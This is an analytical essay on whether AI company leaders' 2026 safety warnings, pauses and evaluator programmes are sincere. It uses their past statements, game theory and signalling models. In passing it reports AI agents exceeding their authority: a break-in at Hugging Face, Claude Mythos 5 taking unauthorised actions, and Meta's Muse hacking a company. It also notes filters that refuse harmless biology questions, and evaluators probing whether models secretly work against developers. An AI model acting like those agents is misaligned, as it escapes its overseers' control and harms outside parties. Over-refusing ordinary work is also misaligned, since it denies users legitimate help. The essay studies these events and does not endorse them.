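A former employee's sacrifice does not prove that his old employer is sincere. Coxon left because he thought Anthropic was acting irresponsibly, and Amodei still holds shares whose value depends on its success. The resignations are good evidence against the claim that AI companies invented the danger to sell products, since people who could lose money by warning of the danger also believe in it. They are much weaker evidence about whether Amodei's proposals would cost Anthropic more than its rivals.

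## Long-held beliefs and ideology

Some of the leaders were arguing about the dangers of AI long before 2026. Elon Musk warned in 2014 that AI was "our biggest existential threat". Two years later Mark Zuckerberg called Musk's fears "hysterical" and urged developers to choose hope over fear. They were still on opposite sides in 2026, by which time each had spent billions on building AI. They took these positions ten years before the newest models existed, so secret evidence about those models cannot explain the positions.

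Beliefs like these matter because evidence about AI rarely points to a single policy. Leaders can agree about how capable a model is and still disagree about how to respond to it. In July 2026, Kimi K3, a Chinese model that anyone could download, matched the leading American models. According to Axios, Jensen Huang argued that month for more open American models, which would give the country's developers and security experts better tools, while Dario Amodei called for mandatory safety testing and tighter controls on the chips and techniques that help China build such models.

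The leaders also differ in what they value. Pillay (2025), in *The ‘Oppenheimer Moment’ That Looms Over Today’s AI Leaders*, quotes Satya Nadella, who said in 2023 that he was "haunted" by how late the industrial revolution had reached the parts of the world where he grew up. He was "not at all worried" about AGI arriving fast. Someone who feels this way will think a delay very harmful.

Beliefs also influence where people work. A person who thinks AI is dangerous may join a lab that promises to be careful, and receive shares in it. His belief and his financial interest then give him reasons to support the same policies, and outsiders cannot easily tell which one he is acting on.

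### Whether to contain AI or spread it

People who want to contain AI fear that dangerous capabilities will reach anyone who wants them, because nobody can monitor or recall a model once others have downloaded it. Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015) illustrates this with an imaginary nuclear weapon that is cheap to make but usually explodes if the builder makes a mistake. The world's elites send instructions to every household to stop any one country from monopolising the weapon, and within a week both hemispheres have blown up.

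People who want AI to be widely distributed fear that a few companies or governments will control it, and that nobody could remove them from power. Zuckerberg said in January 2025 that AI is "only God if only one company or government controls it". He thought distributing it fairly equally was the best way to keep it from getting out of control. Huang says openness makes AI safer. He said developers should work in the open and not "in a dark room" (Nolan, 2025, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says he disagrees with almost everything*).

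The disagreement depends largely on whether defence can keep up with attack. In a hypothetical example, each group with a powerful model has a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe with it. If the groups act independently, the chance that at least one causes a catastrophe is about 1% with ten groups and 63% with 1,000, so spreading AI looks reckless. But if the 1,000 groups' defences stop 999 of every 1,000 attempts, the chance falls to about 0.1%, and no small group has a monopoly to abuse. Lab tests can measure how well a model attacks but not how well a whole society would defend itself.

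Both positions have weaknesses. Defenders need time to repair their systems, and their efforts may not help against an AI that nobody controls. Containment requires trusting the few who keep control, and American labs cannot contain a model that a Chinese lab gives away.

A person can fear both rapid AI development and concentrated control of AI. Musk and Sam Altman now support pacing, but they founded OpenAI in 2015 largely because they feared concentrated control. In an interview that year, which the Future of Life Institute reprints in part, Musk wanted AI to be "widespread" and Altman argued that many AIs could stop a few bad actors. Their co-founder Greg Brockman made the same argument in a 2016 email included in the *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. Zuckerberg made a very similar argument in 2025.

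### What Amodei believed before Anthropic

Astral Codex Ten traces Amodei's concern to October 2013, when he was a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics at Stanford. That month he debated strategy with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small organisation that worked on the dangers of superintelligence. The blog's claim that AI leaders gave "the exact same warnings" before they had companies exaggerates how alarmed Amodei was in 2013.

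Amodei spent much of the debate arguing that MIRI was too pessimistic. MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky described an AI that covers the universe with smiling faces because it maximises those instead of human happiness. According to MIRI's (2014) summary, Amodei found this kind of failure implausible. In the edited transcript, Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy*, he argued that an AI with such a crude goal would probably also misunderstand the world, and so be too incompetent to destroy it. Yudkowsky replied that although an AI has to work in order to be safe, it can work without being safe.

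Amodei was a lead author of the 2016 paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which describes five ways AI systems can do harm that their designers did not intend. In a 2017 interview (Wiblin (2017), in *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world*), he illustrated one of them with an AI that learned to circle a lagoon in a boat-racing game, hitting the same targets repeatedly, because this scored more points than finishing the race. He thought researchers could study such failures in weak systems and apply what they learned to powerful ones.

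By then he worked at OpenAI, which was still a non-profit. He told Wiblin that he saw no reason in principle why AI could not destroy humanity, but that he did not think this was the default outcome. He thought there was perhaps a more than 50% chance that safety would turn out to be manageable, and compared his work to installing a fire alarm. He also worried that a hostile state might misuse an otherwise safe AI, and he still gives this as a reason not to let authoritarian governments build it first.

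In the same interview, Amodei said he was not trying to slow AI down and that safety work might even speed it up a little. That month he told jefftk (*Conversation with Dario Amodei*, 2017) that the most valuable safety research also helps solve present problems. So in 2013 and 2017 he expected safety and progress to go together. By 2026 his view had changed substantially, and he thought safety needed extra time.

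### What the other leaders believed

Altman was more alarmed than Amodei in early 2015, when he ran the start-up investor Y Combinator. In *Machine intelligence, part 1*, he called superhuman AI "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". In *Machine intelligence, part 2*, he asked all governments to regulate it. He suggested that companies regularly show regulators what their systems can do, and that self-improving software require human intervention before each new round of improvement. The waiting period that Amodei proposed in 2026 has a similar purpose.

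Altman and Amodei did not reach these views independently. Altman thanked Holden Karnofsky, Luke Muehlhauser and "especially Dario" for reading drafts of the essays. Karnofsky and Muehlhauser had both taken part in the 2013 debate. Altman also recommended *Superintelligence*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and Muehlhauser had been organising a reading group for the book before it came out. Altman and Amodei's agreement is therefore weaker evidence of danger than agreement between strangers would be.

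Musk was running Tesla and SpaceX when he gave his warnings in 2014. He had also invested in DeepMind and another AI start-up, which he said he did to keep an eye on the field, not to make money. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015) records that he had given $10 million to research on the risks of AI by August 2015. His fear of concentrated power was sincere enough that he expressed it in private. In February 2016 he wrote to Brockman that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its victory would be very bad news because of its "one mind to rule the world" philosophy.

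Demis Hassabis co-founded DeepMind in 2010 and sold it to Google in 2014. He, Altman and Amodei all signed the May 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Pillay reports that Hassabis has long favoured new international institutions, with the physics laboratory CERN as one model. The standards body he proposed in July 2026 fits that preference, though he designed it for the United States.

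When Zuckerberg dismissed Musk's fears in 2016, he already had a large AI laboratory, run by Yann LeCun. In 2019 LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in *Scientific American* that people want to dominate one another because of how humans evolved, and that an intelligent machine need not share this drive. LeCun also thinks that language models, the basis of today's leading systems, cannot reach human-level intelligence by themselves. He left Meta in 2025 and started a company to develop a different kind of AI. He remained unalarmed after the move, although neither job gave him a financial reason to change his mind.

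### Who had money at stake

| Leader | Date | What he ran or owned | What he said |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | 2013 | No AI company; a university researcher | Safety matters, but some feared failures are implausible |
| Musk | 2014 | Tesla and SpaceX; small investments in AI | AI is the biggest existential threat |
| Altman | 2015 | Y Combinator, an investor in start-ups | Governments should regulate superhuman AI |
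| Zuckerberg | 2016 | Facebook, including its AI laboratory | Fears of AI are far-fetched |
| LeCun | 2019 | Chief AI scientist at Facebook | Intelligent machines need not want to dominate |
| Hassabis | 2023 | Google DeepMind | Extinction risk should be a global priority |
| Nadella | 2023 | Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor | The benefits matter more than worries about AGI |
| Huang | 2025 | Nvidia | AI is safer when people build it in the open |

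The statements in the table predict the leaders' 2026 positions well. Leaders who had called AI an extinction risk supported pacing, and those who had dismissed the fears opposed it. Nadella, who had stressed AI's benefits, gave pacing only partial support. Long-held beliefs therefore explain the leaders' positions better than recent test results do.

Long-held beliefs alone cannot explain why Amodei, Altman and Hassabis called for a slower pace in 2026 rather than earlier. All three signed the statement on extinction in 2023, but not the open letter that had called for a pause two months before. For the next three years they still believed AI might kill everyone, and they kept building it as fast as they could.

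Only Amodei, Musk and Altman spoke before they had much to gain from AI. Their early warnings are good evidence of sincerity, because financial interest alone would have given them no reason to speak then. The evidence is weaker for Altman than the dates suggest. OpenAI opened ten months after his first essay, but he proposed starting such a lab to Musk after only three. In May 2015 he wrote that humanity almost certainly could not stop itself from developing AI, so "someone other than Google" should do it first. The next month he suggested delaying a public letter on regulation until the new lab was under way.

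Altman seems to have taken both the danger and the business opportunity of AI seriously from the start. Galef (2015), in *Sam Altman Investing in ‘AI Safety Research’*, quotes him as saying that AI would probably lead to the end of the world but that "in the meantime, there'll be great companies". He added that if he were president, he might commit $100 billion to AI safety research.

Hassabis and the opponents of pacing may be just as sincere, but the dates of their statements in the table do not show it, because they already ran AI businesses by then.

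### Government, markets and China

Some supporters of pacing are also wary of regulation. Altman wrote in 2015 that governments often over-regulate technology, but he made an exception for AI because human survival was at stake. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei warned that rules often backfire and can destroy economic value, and he granted that people who doubt the risks might be right. He wanted companies to act voluntarily and governments to intervene no more than necessary.

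Opponents of pacing also rely on the law, not just markets. Nadella said in February 2025 that the law would do most to limit powerful AI, because problems would reach the courts before the systems became truly dangerous. That view requires strong courts and someone to sue, but no agency that approves models in advance. It also assumes that smaller harms, such as an AI agent emptying a bank account, will come first, because a court could not award damages after a catastrophe that killed everyone.

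Almost all of the leaders want America to stay ahead of China, but they disagree about how to do it. In April 2025 Amodei said that nearly every decision he made was "balanced on the edge of a knife", because building too fast might make humanity lose control of AI and building too slowly might let authoritarian countries win. He therefore wants to keep chips from China. Huang also worries about American leadership, but he thinks it depends on developers around the world using American technology, so he wants to sell chips to China.

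### Changes of position

Musk appeared to reverse his position in 2023. In March he signed the open letter asking all labs to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. In July he launched xAI to compete with OpenAI. "There's two choices, either be a spectator or a participant," he explained, according to Fortune (2023). He also said he did not want a "unipolar world" in which one company dominates AI.

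Musk registered xAI in Nevada on 9 March 2023, about two weeks before the letter appeared, so he was asking other companies to pause while he prepared to compete with them. This was not necessarily hypocritical, because the letter asked for a joint pause. But a new company would have gained the most from a six-month pause by the leading companies. Musk still feared, as he had in 2015, that a single company would dominate AI, but by 2023 the company he feared was OpenAI, which he had helped to found.

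Altman changed his position on regulation more than once. In May 2023 he asked a Senate subcommittee for an agency to license the most capable models. The same month, OpenAI proposed strict oversight for future superintelligence but no licences or audits for systems below "a significant capability threshold". Two years later Altman told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous for America's lead in AI. By September 2026 he was again welcoming federal safety rules.

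In 2015 he had rejected the argument he made in 2025. He thought then that America's head start was so large that a little regulation would not let other countries overtake it. By 2025 Chinese labs had closed much of the gap, which gave him an honest reason to change his mind, but OpenAI had also become a company that such rules would bind. His statements could be consistent if he thought the models of 2025 were still below the capability threshold in the 2023 proposal. The proposal put no number on that threshold, so nobody outside OpenAI can check whether the models were below it.

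OpenAI's move toward less openness was consistent with views its founders expressed early on. Its founding statement, in MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015), promised to distribute AI as broadly "as is possible safely". In January 2016, a reader sent Musk the Slate Star Codex essay and warned him that openness might be dangerous. OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, replied to his co-founders that it would make sense to become less open as they got closer to building AI. He added that sharing everything was the right strategy for now, partly because it helped recruitment, and Musk agreed.

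Zuckerberg has also become more cautious about open-source AI. In 2024 he argued in an essay that it was the path forward, but in 2025 he wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it released openly.

Amodei's change is easier to reconcile with steady beliefs, because he had said in advance what would change his mind. In January 2026 he wrote that much stronger action might become necessary, but only after "stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger than we have today". In September he cited the Hugging Face break-in and the acceleration of AI research as such evidence. His condition was vague enough that he could decide when events had met it, but Musk and Altman gave no comparable warning of their changes.

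The leaders' beliefs about whether AI is dangerous have generally lasted longer than their beliefs about what to do about it. Altman and Musk wanted to spread AI when Google was ahead, and Altman came to favour limits once OpenAI was among the leaders. This pattern fits financial interest better than fixed ideology, but Amodei's record fits that explanation less well. Astral Codex Ten reports that in 2017, when OpenAI was small and had no product to protect, he was already trying to get rival labs to cooperate to prevent an arms race.

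### Why people who fear AI end up building it

The founders of several AI labs fear AI, and that fear is part of why they started them. Amodei described the reasoning in 2017, when he said OpenAI's general view was that people who want to make AI safe have to work at the forefront of it. This view gives people who fear AI a reason to build a leading lab. People who fear AI but don't share this view might become academics or campaigners instead.

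Founders have also tended to distrust whoever was ahead of them. Altman and Musk started OpenAI because they did not want Google to build AGI first. Amodei and his colleagues left OpenAI and started Anthropic because they doubted OpenAI's commitment to safety. Musk then started xAI to compete with OpenAI. Each founder thought the world would be safer if he ran a new lab, and each new lab increased the competition. People with the self-favouring prior that Cowen and Hanson describe would behave this way, although some of the founders may have been right about their rivals.

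Staff choose labs for similar reasons. Musk wrote in December 2015 that the whole point of OpenAI's launch announcement was to attract talented people. In his draft, he told them that the pay was low compared with other offers and that he hoped the goal would matter most to them. Such an offer appeals mainly to people who share the goal. But the founders also raised salaries by $100,000 the day after the launch, when they expected DeepMind to make large counter-offers.

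Selection of this kind can make a lab's staff much more worried than other researchers, even if the staff have no secret evidence. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 researchers think dangerous AI is close. If half of those 100 join a lab but only 5% of the other 900 do, 50 of the lab's 95 staff share the belief, or 53%, compared with 10% of the field. The same process could fill another company with people who think the danger is exaggerated.

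A founder's early belief is good evidence that he was sincere when he started, but poor evidence that he was right. If only people who feared AI founded careful labs, every such lab would have a founder with a long record of warnings, whether the danger was real or not. Anthropic's founders also believed in 2021 that language models would keep improving with more computing power, and the company's success supports that belief. It does not show they were right about the danger, because a company can sell excellent models whether or not later ones would escape human control.

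People can also gain a financial reason to keep a belief they formed without one. Amodei said in 2017 that he had "no interest in getting rich from AGI", and he may well have meant it. But if he now concluded the danger was small, he would have to tell thousands of employees, many of whom joined because of that danger, that Anthropic's founding purpose was a mistake. Huang would face a similar difficulty if he concluded the danger was large, because he would have to ask his customers to use Nvidia's chips more slowly.

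## Statements and pauses as strategic signals

Leaders choose when to speak and to whom, even when they believe everything they say. Amodei published his second essay on 30 November 2026, while Congress was negotiating a defence bill that had to pass by the end of the year. In it, he backs three export-control measures that some lawmakers wanted to add to the bill. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reports that Huang was due to brief three House committees the next day on how Nvidia follows the existing export rules. It adds that Democratic victories in the midterm elections had made an AI safety law more likely.

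Statements like this one reach at least five audiences:

- Legislators decide whether to pass new rules and which companies the rules will cover.
- Rivals decide whether to match a slowdown or take advantage of it.
- Recruits decide which lab to join, and some care how careful it is.
- Investors decide how much a company's shares are worth.
- Foreign governments, above all China's, decide whether an American offer to coordinate is serious.

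### How much a cheap statement can convey

Cheap talk can carry information even though the speaker gives up nothing to send it and nobody can verify it. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) works out how much information it can carry. In the paper's model, a speaker who knows more than the listener sends a message, and the listener then takes an action that affects them both.

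Suppose a company knows how dangerous its new model is on a scale from 0 to 100, with every level equally likely. A regulator wants restrictions that match the danger, but the company wants them 10 points stricter. If the regulator believed the company, the company would report a danger of 40 as 50. The regulator would learn to subtract 10, the company would start adding 20, and soon the regulator could not tell the exact danger from the company's reports.

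The company can still be believed if it sends a vaguer message, saying only "low" when the danger is below 30 and "high" when it is above. The regulator then sets restrictions at the average danger in each range, 15 for "low" and 65 for "high". At a danger of exactly 30, the company wants restrictions of 40, halfway between the two, so it likes both equally. At any other level, it prefers the restrictions that follow from the truthful message, so it has no reason to lie.

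If the company wanted restrictions only 5 points stricter, it could credibly distinguish three levels of danger. If it wanted them 25 or more points stricter, it would always say "high", and the regulator would learn nothing. Crawford and Sobel show that messages become more informative in this sense as the two sides' preferences become more similar. At the extremes, according to a lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare, people with the same interests can tell each other everything, while people with directly opposed interests can communicate nothing. *An experimental study of strategic information transmission* found that people's messages did become less informative as preferences diverged.

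The company in this example may sincerely think the regulator is too relaxed, but even without greed or cynicism, that disagreement means the regulator can't rely on its exact claims. When Amodei tells a sceptical White House that the danger is rising, officials who know he wants stricter rules than they do will discount his warning even if they think he is honest. They should discount Huang's reassurances in the same way if they think he wants looser rules than they do.

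Few public statements can be false without some risk to the speaker. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* treats cheap talk as one end of a range and claims that an audience can check as the other. A false sentence in Anthropic's S-1 could lead to a lawsuit, while one in an essay by Amodei would mostly damage his reputation.

### When an action reveals sincerity

A costly signal is an action that would be too burdensome for someone who did not mean it. The economist Michael Spence gave the classic example in *Job Market Signaling* (1973). Employers cannot see how able an applicant is, but able people need less effort to get a degree. Employers can therefore infer something about ability from a degree, even if the course taught nothing useful.

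Delaying a model can signal sincere concern about safety because the net cost is lower for a lab that has that concern. Suppose a delay would cost any lab $2 billion in sales. A sincere lab thinks the added safety is worth $1 billion, so its net cost is $1 billion, while a cynical lab puts no value on safety and bears the full $2 billion. If a reputation for caution is worth $1.5 billion, only the sincere lab will delay. If the reputation is worth $3 billion, perhaps because Congress is about to write rules, both labs will delay and outsiders won't be able to tell which one is sincere.

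This is why critics care about timing. Tech Trenches, a software developer's blog, lists AI warnings since 2019 and notes that each one in 2026 came close to a product launch or a financing event. The blogger admits that he cannot prove anyone planned the timing. Anthropic also had so many such events that autumn that a warning was likely to fall near one by chance. It released a major model on 22 September, published its S-1 on 26 October, released two more models on 9 November and listed its shares on 19 November. Every day between Amodei's two essays was within 17 days of one of these events.

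### Why a worried company might keep racing

Critics also say that AI leaders would stop building AI if they believed their own warnings. A simple game shows why leaders who do believe them might keep building. Two companies each choose to pace or race, and higher numbers are better for the company that gets them.

| | Rival paces | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Company paces** | 3 each | Company 1, rival 4 |
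| **Company races** | Company 4, rival 1 | 2 each |

If the rival paces, the company gets 4 by racing and 3 by pacing. If the rival races, it gets 2 by racing and 1 by pacing. Racing is better either way, so both companies race and get 2, although each would get 3 if both paced. A sincere company in this position races unless a limit binds everyone, and it asks for such a limit.

A cynical company that doesn't care about safety could face the same numbers. It might value a joint limit at 3 because the limit would protect its lead. It too would race alone while asking for a joint limit. Since both companies are equally likely to make this request, the request alone is not evidence of sincerity or cynicism.

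The critics have a stronger case against someone who expects racing to end in disaster. Suppose that when both companies race, each gets 0 instead of 2. A company that expects its rival to race now does better by pacing, since it gets 1 instead of 0. But this assumes that one company's restraint would make the world much safer. Amodei believes that having a careful company at the frontier reduces the overall risk, so he would not accept that assumption about Anthropic.

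A law can change the game by penalizing any company that races. With a penalty of 1.5, a company that races while the other paces gets 2.5 instead of 4, which is less than the 3 it would get by pacing too. If both race, each gets 0.5, which is less than the 1 it would get by pacing while the other races. Both companies therefore pace, whatever they expect of each other.

The companies might also both pace without a law if they play many times. Suppose each paces until the other races, and then races forever. A company that breaks this arrangement gains 1 in that round and loses 1 in every later round, so keeping to it is worthwhile if the company values each round at least half as much as the one before. However, each company must be able to tell whether the other is pacing, and embedded evaluators could help with this. The arrangement also fails if a company thinks one burst of racing would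 put it permanently ahead.

*Coordinated Pausing*, a proposal from the Centre for the Governance of AI, would base a joint pause on test results. When a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer pauses some of its research, and other developers, once notified, pause related work. They resume once they meet safety thresholds. In the simplest version, pausing is voluntary and only public pressure enforces it, so a company could still gain by carrying on while the others wait.

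### What the pauses and delays cost

The labs have taken some steps on their own. Outsiders learn more from these steps when they are expensive, verifiable and hard to undo.

| Action (2026) | Cost to the company | What outsiders can check | How easily the company can undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pauses training | Research time | Little beyond its own account | It can restart at any time |
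| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | Sales of a new model | Whether the model is on sale | It can release the model later |
| Anthropic withholds Mythos | About four months of wider sales | The date of general release | It cannot recover those months |
| Anthropic delays pretraining | Part of its lead | Neither the old start date nor the new one | It can start whenever it chooses |
| Anthropic's 14-day rule | Two weeks of research help from each new model | Nothing yet | It can drop the rule |
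| Meta delays Muse | Users and sales | Little beyond its own account | It can release Muse whenever it chooses |
| Labs admit evaluators | Staff time, secrecy and perhaps embarrassment | The evaluators' reports | It can end the access but not withdraw the reports |

The weeks when US export controls forced Anthropic to suspend two models don't belong in the table, because a forced suspension isn't evidence of the company's intentions.

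### OpenAI's pauses and the shelved model

According to Axios, Altman said the Hugging Face break-in was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and that it forced OpenAI to pause its training. OpenAI said in August that it had stopped one kind of reinforcement learning for two weeks and was holding back its largest planned run, which it restarted on 28 August. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that on 28 September OpenAI also halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised safety concerns. OpenAI said it had to balance the model's capability against unauthorised behaviour.

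Both decisions probably hurt OpenAI in some way, but a company that cared only about its own legal and commercial position might have made them too. Its agents had just attacked another business. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November and that the state's attorney general called the break-in one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". An agent that exceeds its instructions is also a faulty product. Huang would tell a company to hold such a model back, so shelving it does not show that OpenAI's leaders want to go slower than he does with models in which they have found no fault.

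Anthropic, too, paused training for several weeks that summer. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the pause followed two incidents, in one of which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions. The same doubt applies to this pause, since Anthropic also had a recent failure to answer for.

### Anthropic's withheld Mythos release

*I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei, in his October reply to Calvin, explained the Mythos delay and listed nine decisions that he said had hurt Anthropic commercially but made AI safer. Anthropic had its first Mythos-class models in February but limited access to partners working on cyberdefence until June, when it had stronger safeguards against the models' use in cyberattacks. Amodei wrote that the delay probably sacrificed "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", but that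 many companies used the time to secure their systems.

This delay was the largest sacrifice in the table, and the public could at least see when general access began. By October, Anthropic considered GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, nearly as good as Mythos at exploiting security flaws. The four months were therefore a large part of the time when Mythos had anything close to a monopoly on those skills.

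Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, accepts in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that the decisions on Amodei's list were expensive. But he thinks other legitimate considerations forced Anthropic to make several of them, including in ways the public could not see. Delaying the release of Mythos also did little to slow research, because Anthropic could keep using the model itself while others waited. A company can therefore withhold a release while racing to build its next model.

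Another item on Amodei's list is easier for outsiders to check. Anthropic's filters block so many biological questions, including harmless ones, that biologists joke about it and competitors advertise their own models as more permissive. Amodei says Anthropic has spent months trying to reduce these false alarms, but accepts them because it wants to stop every attempt to build a biological weapon. Any biologist with an account can confirm that the filters exist, and Anthropic loses customers as long as it keeps the filters.

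### The delayed training run

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved the start of its next model's pretraining from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Anthropic wanted to improve its security and the model's alignment, that no particular incident had prompted the decision, and that the company would wait longer if it was not satisfied by January. Six weeks would be half of a three-month lead, and Amodei called the delay substantial because leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart.

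Tech Trenches makes the strongest objection, that outsiders cannot verify the delay. They never saw the original schedule, they will not see when training begins, and Anthropic alone decides when its safety work is good enough. The blogger still believes the company postponed something, because it had already disclosed the delay in its S-1, where a false statement carries legal risk.

But even a real delay may have hurt Anthropic less than Amodei suggests. Large projects get delayed for ordinary reasons, such as late equipment, and a company can describe such a delay as caution. Anthropic can also use the idle computers to serve customers or run other experiments. Meanwhile, it kept releasing finished products, although it was holding back some newer models from general release until it had better filters against misuse.

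### The 14-day rule

Amodei announced a second measure alongside the delay. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research meant to make later models more capable, but may still use it for work on alignment, safety and security. Amodei calls the rule an experiment.

The wait is about a sixth to a quarter of the 60 to 90 days he wants the law to impose on every frontier lab. This gap doesn't prove bad faith. In the racing game, a sincere company would also do less on its own than it asks of everyone, because its rivals gain from any time it gives up.

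Enforcement is a bigger problem. Much research could serve both safety and capability, and Anthropic itself decides which kind a project is. Tech Trenches notes that Amodei suggests an evaluator could judge such cases, but he does not say that anyone checks the 14 days or will publish a record of how staff used the model. The blogger criticizes the experiment by quoting Amodei's own statement that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". Amodei wrote that to argue for a law, but it applies equally to his experiment.

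Anthropic has also shown that it can withdraw a voluntary commitment. Calvin complained that version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from February 2026, abandoned the company's promises to slow down or stop on its own if it could not give enough assurance about risk. Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility. The game predicts such a change, since a company has most reason to regret a promise to slow down on its own. The change also gives outsiders a reason to put less weight on the next promise.

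### Meta's delay of Muse

Outsiders cannot see Meta's or Anthropic's original schedules, so they have only Zuckerberg's word that safety and security concerns delayed Muse.

Zuckerberg used the delay to argue against a common slowdown, so it served his policy position as well as his customers. He also had to answer for a recent incident in which, according to KTVU's list, Meta's Muse AI hacked another company on 5 August after an outside firm misconfigured a security test and left the AI with internet access. The delay shows that Meta will hold back a product it has doubts about, but not that every lab would do so, or that a lab would hold back an internal model that no customer uses.

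### What the labs have delivered on embedded evaluators

Admitting outside evaluators may be a better signal than a delay. It should hurt a careless lab more than a careful one, as Spence's theory requires, because a careless lab is more likely to have dangerous secrets to expose. But the signal's value depends on what access the evaluators get. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that the behaviour behind the Hugging Face break-in arose well before release, so testing only the finished model could not have caught it.

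Anthropic had promised to bring in evaluators in Amodei's September essay. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026), published on 15 October, announced that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access. The company was also working with SecureBio and Accenture, and was in early talks with Hugging Face. Evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess.

Anthropic gave six METR researchers company computers, office space and internal tools similar to those of its own risk teams. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that staff may talk to them as they would to a colleague, except about customers' data, legally privileged material and details of how Anthropic designs its models. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can demand redactions in a few categories set in advance. METR may say publicly whether it thinks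 the redactions were justified. Evaluators in the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers, such as SecureBio, get less access and need the company's approval to publish.

Anthropic gave independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks, and compared them to the examiners that regulators station inside large banks. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs replied that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab", and said that big banks get whole teams of examiners and decades of established procedure. He told Global Security Mag (*Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*) that such a small team would spend most of its time just keeping up with the documents, though he still preferred the arrangement to having none.

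OpenAI took longer and has delivered less. Altman promised employee-like access on 12 September, and on 16 November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations:

- Apollo Research is sending six people for four months to find out whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, and the two have provisionally agreed on a test of OpenAI's monitoring.
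- Transluce will spend six weeks assessing OpenAI's own alignment tests.
- Goodfire will study the inner workings of models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers.

Embedded evaluators work under narrower terms than employees. OpenAI limits Apollo's access to agreed questions, models and periods, and chooses which employees the team may interview, although Apollo can suggest names. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI may withhold information to protect security or intellectual property, but not because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. However, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls Apollo's right to explain these limits in public an essential part of the agreement, so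 readers should at least learn where the gaps are.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of evaluators but concludes that the programme does not meet Altman's pledge. He notes that OpenAI presents it as fulfilling the White House accord and does not mention the stronger promise of 12 September. He also thinks Goodfire's part looks more like contract work than independent assessment. He argues that neither lab has provided full employee-like access, partly because both have intellectual property to protect. Openness does put that property at risk, but a lab could also cite this risk to justify withholding almost anything.

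### Reassurance is also a signal

Huang risks as little by saying there is no chance of AI ending the world by 2030 as Amodei does by issuing a warning. People could hold Huang to his statement only if the world survived, and then he would look sensible.

His reassurance also serves a political purpose. After his talk at the Dreamforce conference in September, he told CNBC that new AI regulations were "completely unnecessary" because laws on product reliability already exist, according to BOL News. Zuckerberg likewise argued that fear of liability gives labs a reason to be careful, and he told customers that trust and alignment were becoming what distinguishes AI agents from one another. With that argument, he assures regulators that they don't need to intervene and customers that Meta's agents are safe to buy.

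The conference was a sales event with about 12,000 people. Salesforce, the host, had recently expanded a partnership with Anthropic and announced a new model built on Nvidia's technology. Its chief executive, Marc Benioff, avoided taking sides between his two partners. He said that companies should slow down or speed up as they saw fit, and then "be held accountable".

Huang and Zuckerberg could make their reassurance more credible by putting more money at risk if they are wrong. Zuckerberg, for example, could support a law that makes developers pay for any harm their agents cause, even without proof of carelessness. Such a law would cost Meta little if its agents are as safe as he says and a great deal if they are not. Relying on existing liability law is a weaker signal, because Meta is already subject to it.

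### The "Race to the Top"

Anthropic's founding strategy depends on signals changing how other companies behave. Amodei calls it the "Race to the Top", by which he means showing that a responsible practice is possible and letting competition push other labs to adopt it, rather than building safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI.

His main example is hiring. When a candidate joins Anthropic because it is known for some good practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. After a few candidates have done so, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He thinks customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. In June Amodei wrote that Anthropic's peers were starting to agree with positions it had held for years, although public pressure and the events of that year could also have changed their views.

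Amodei admits that the strategy works best for the leading company and that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. He adds that it still works to some extent for a company that is behind. This weakens the case for leading no matter what, and it is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's remark, on Calvin's list, that "you can't do safety from second place".

Mowshowitz argues that by competing on both safety and capabilities, Anthropic leads its rivals to copy some of its safety practices but also to race harder towards superintelligence. That is a bad exchange if, as he believes, Anthropic's standards are still far too low. His smaller worry about the hiring story is that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic may name the practices they think it likes to hear about, which would give other labs a false idea of what recruits want.

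Some critics accept that Anthropic's people are sincere but object to the example they set. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, thinks Amodei and his co-founder Jack Clark "aren't faking it", but also quotes the commentator Liron Shapira, who says that by building AI, Anthropic "makes it okay for anybody to build AI". On this view, the company's most visible signal is its existence, from which everyone can infer that worried experts consider the work safe enough to do.

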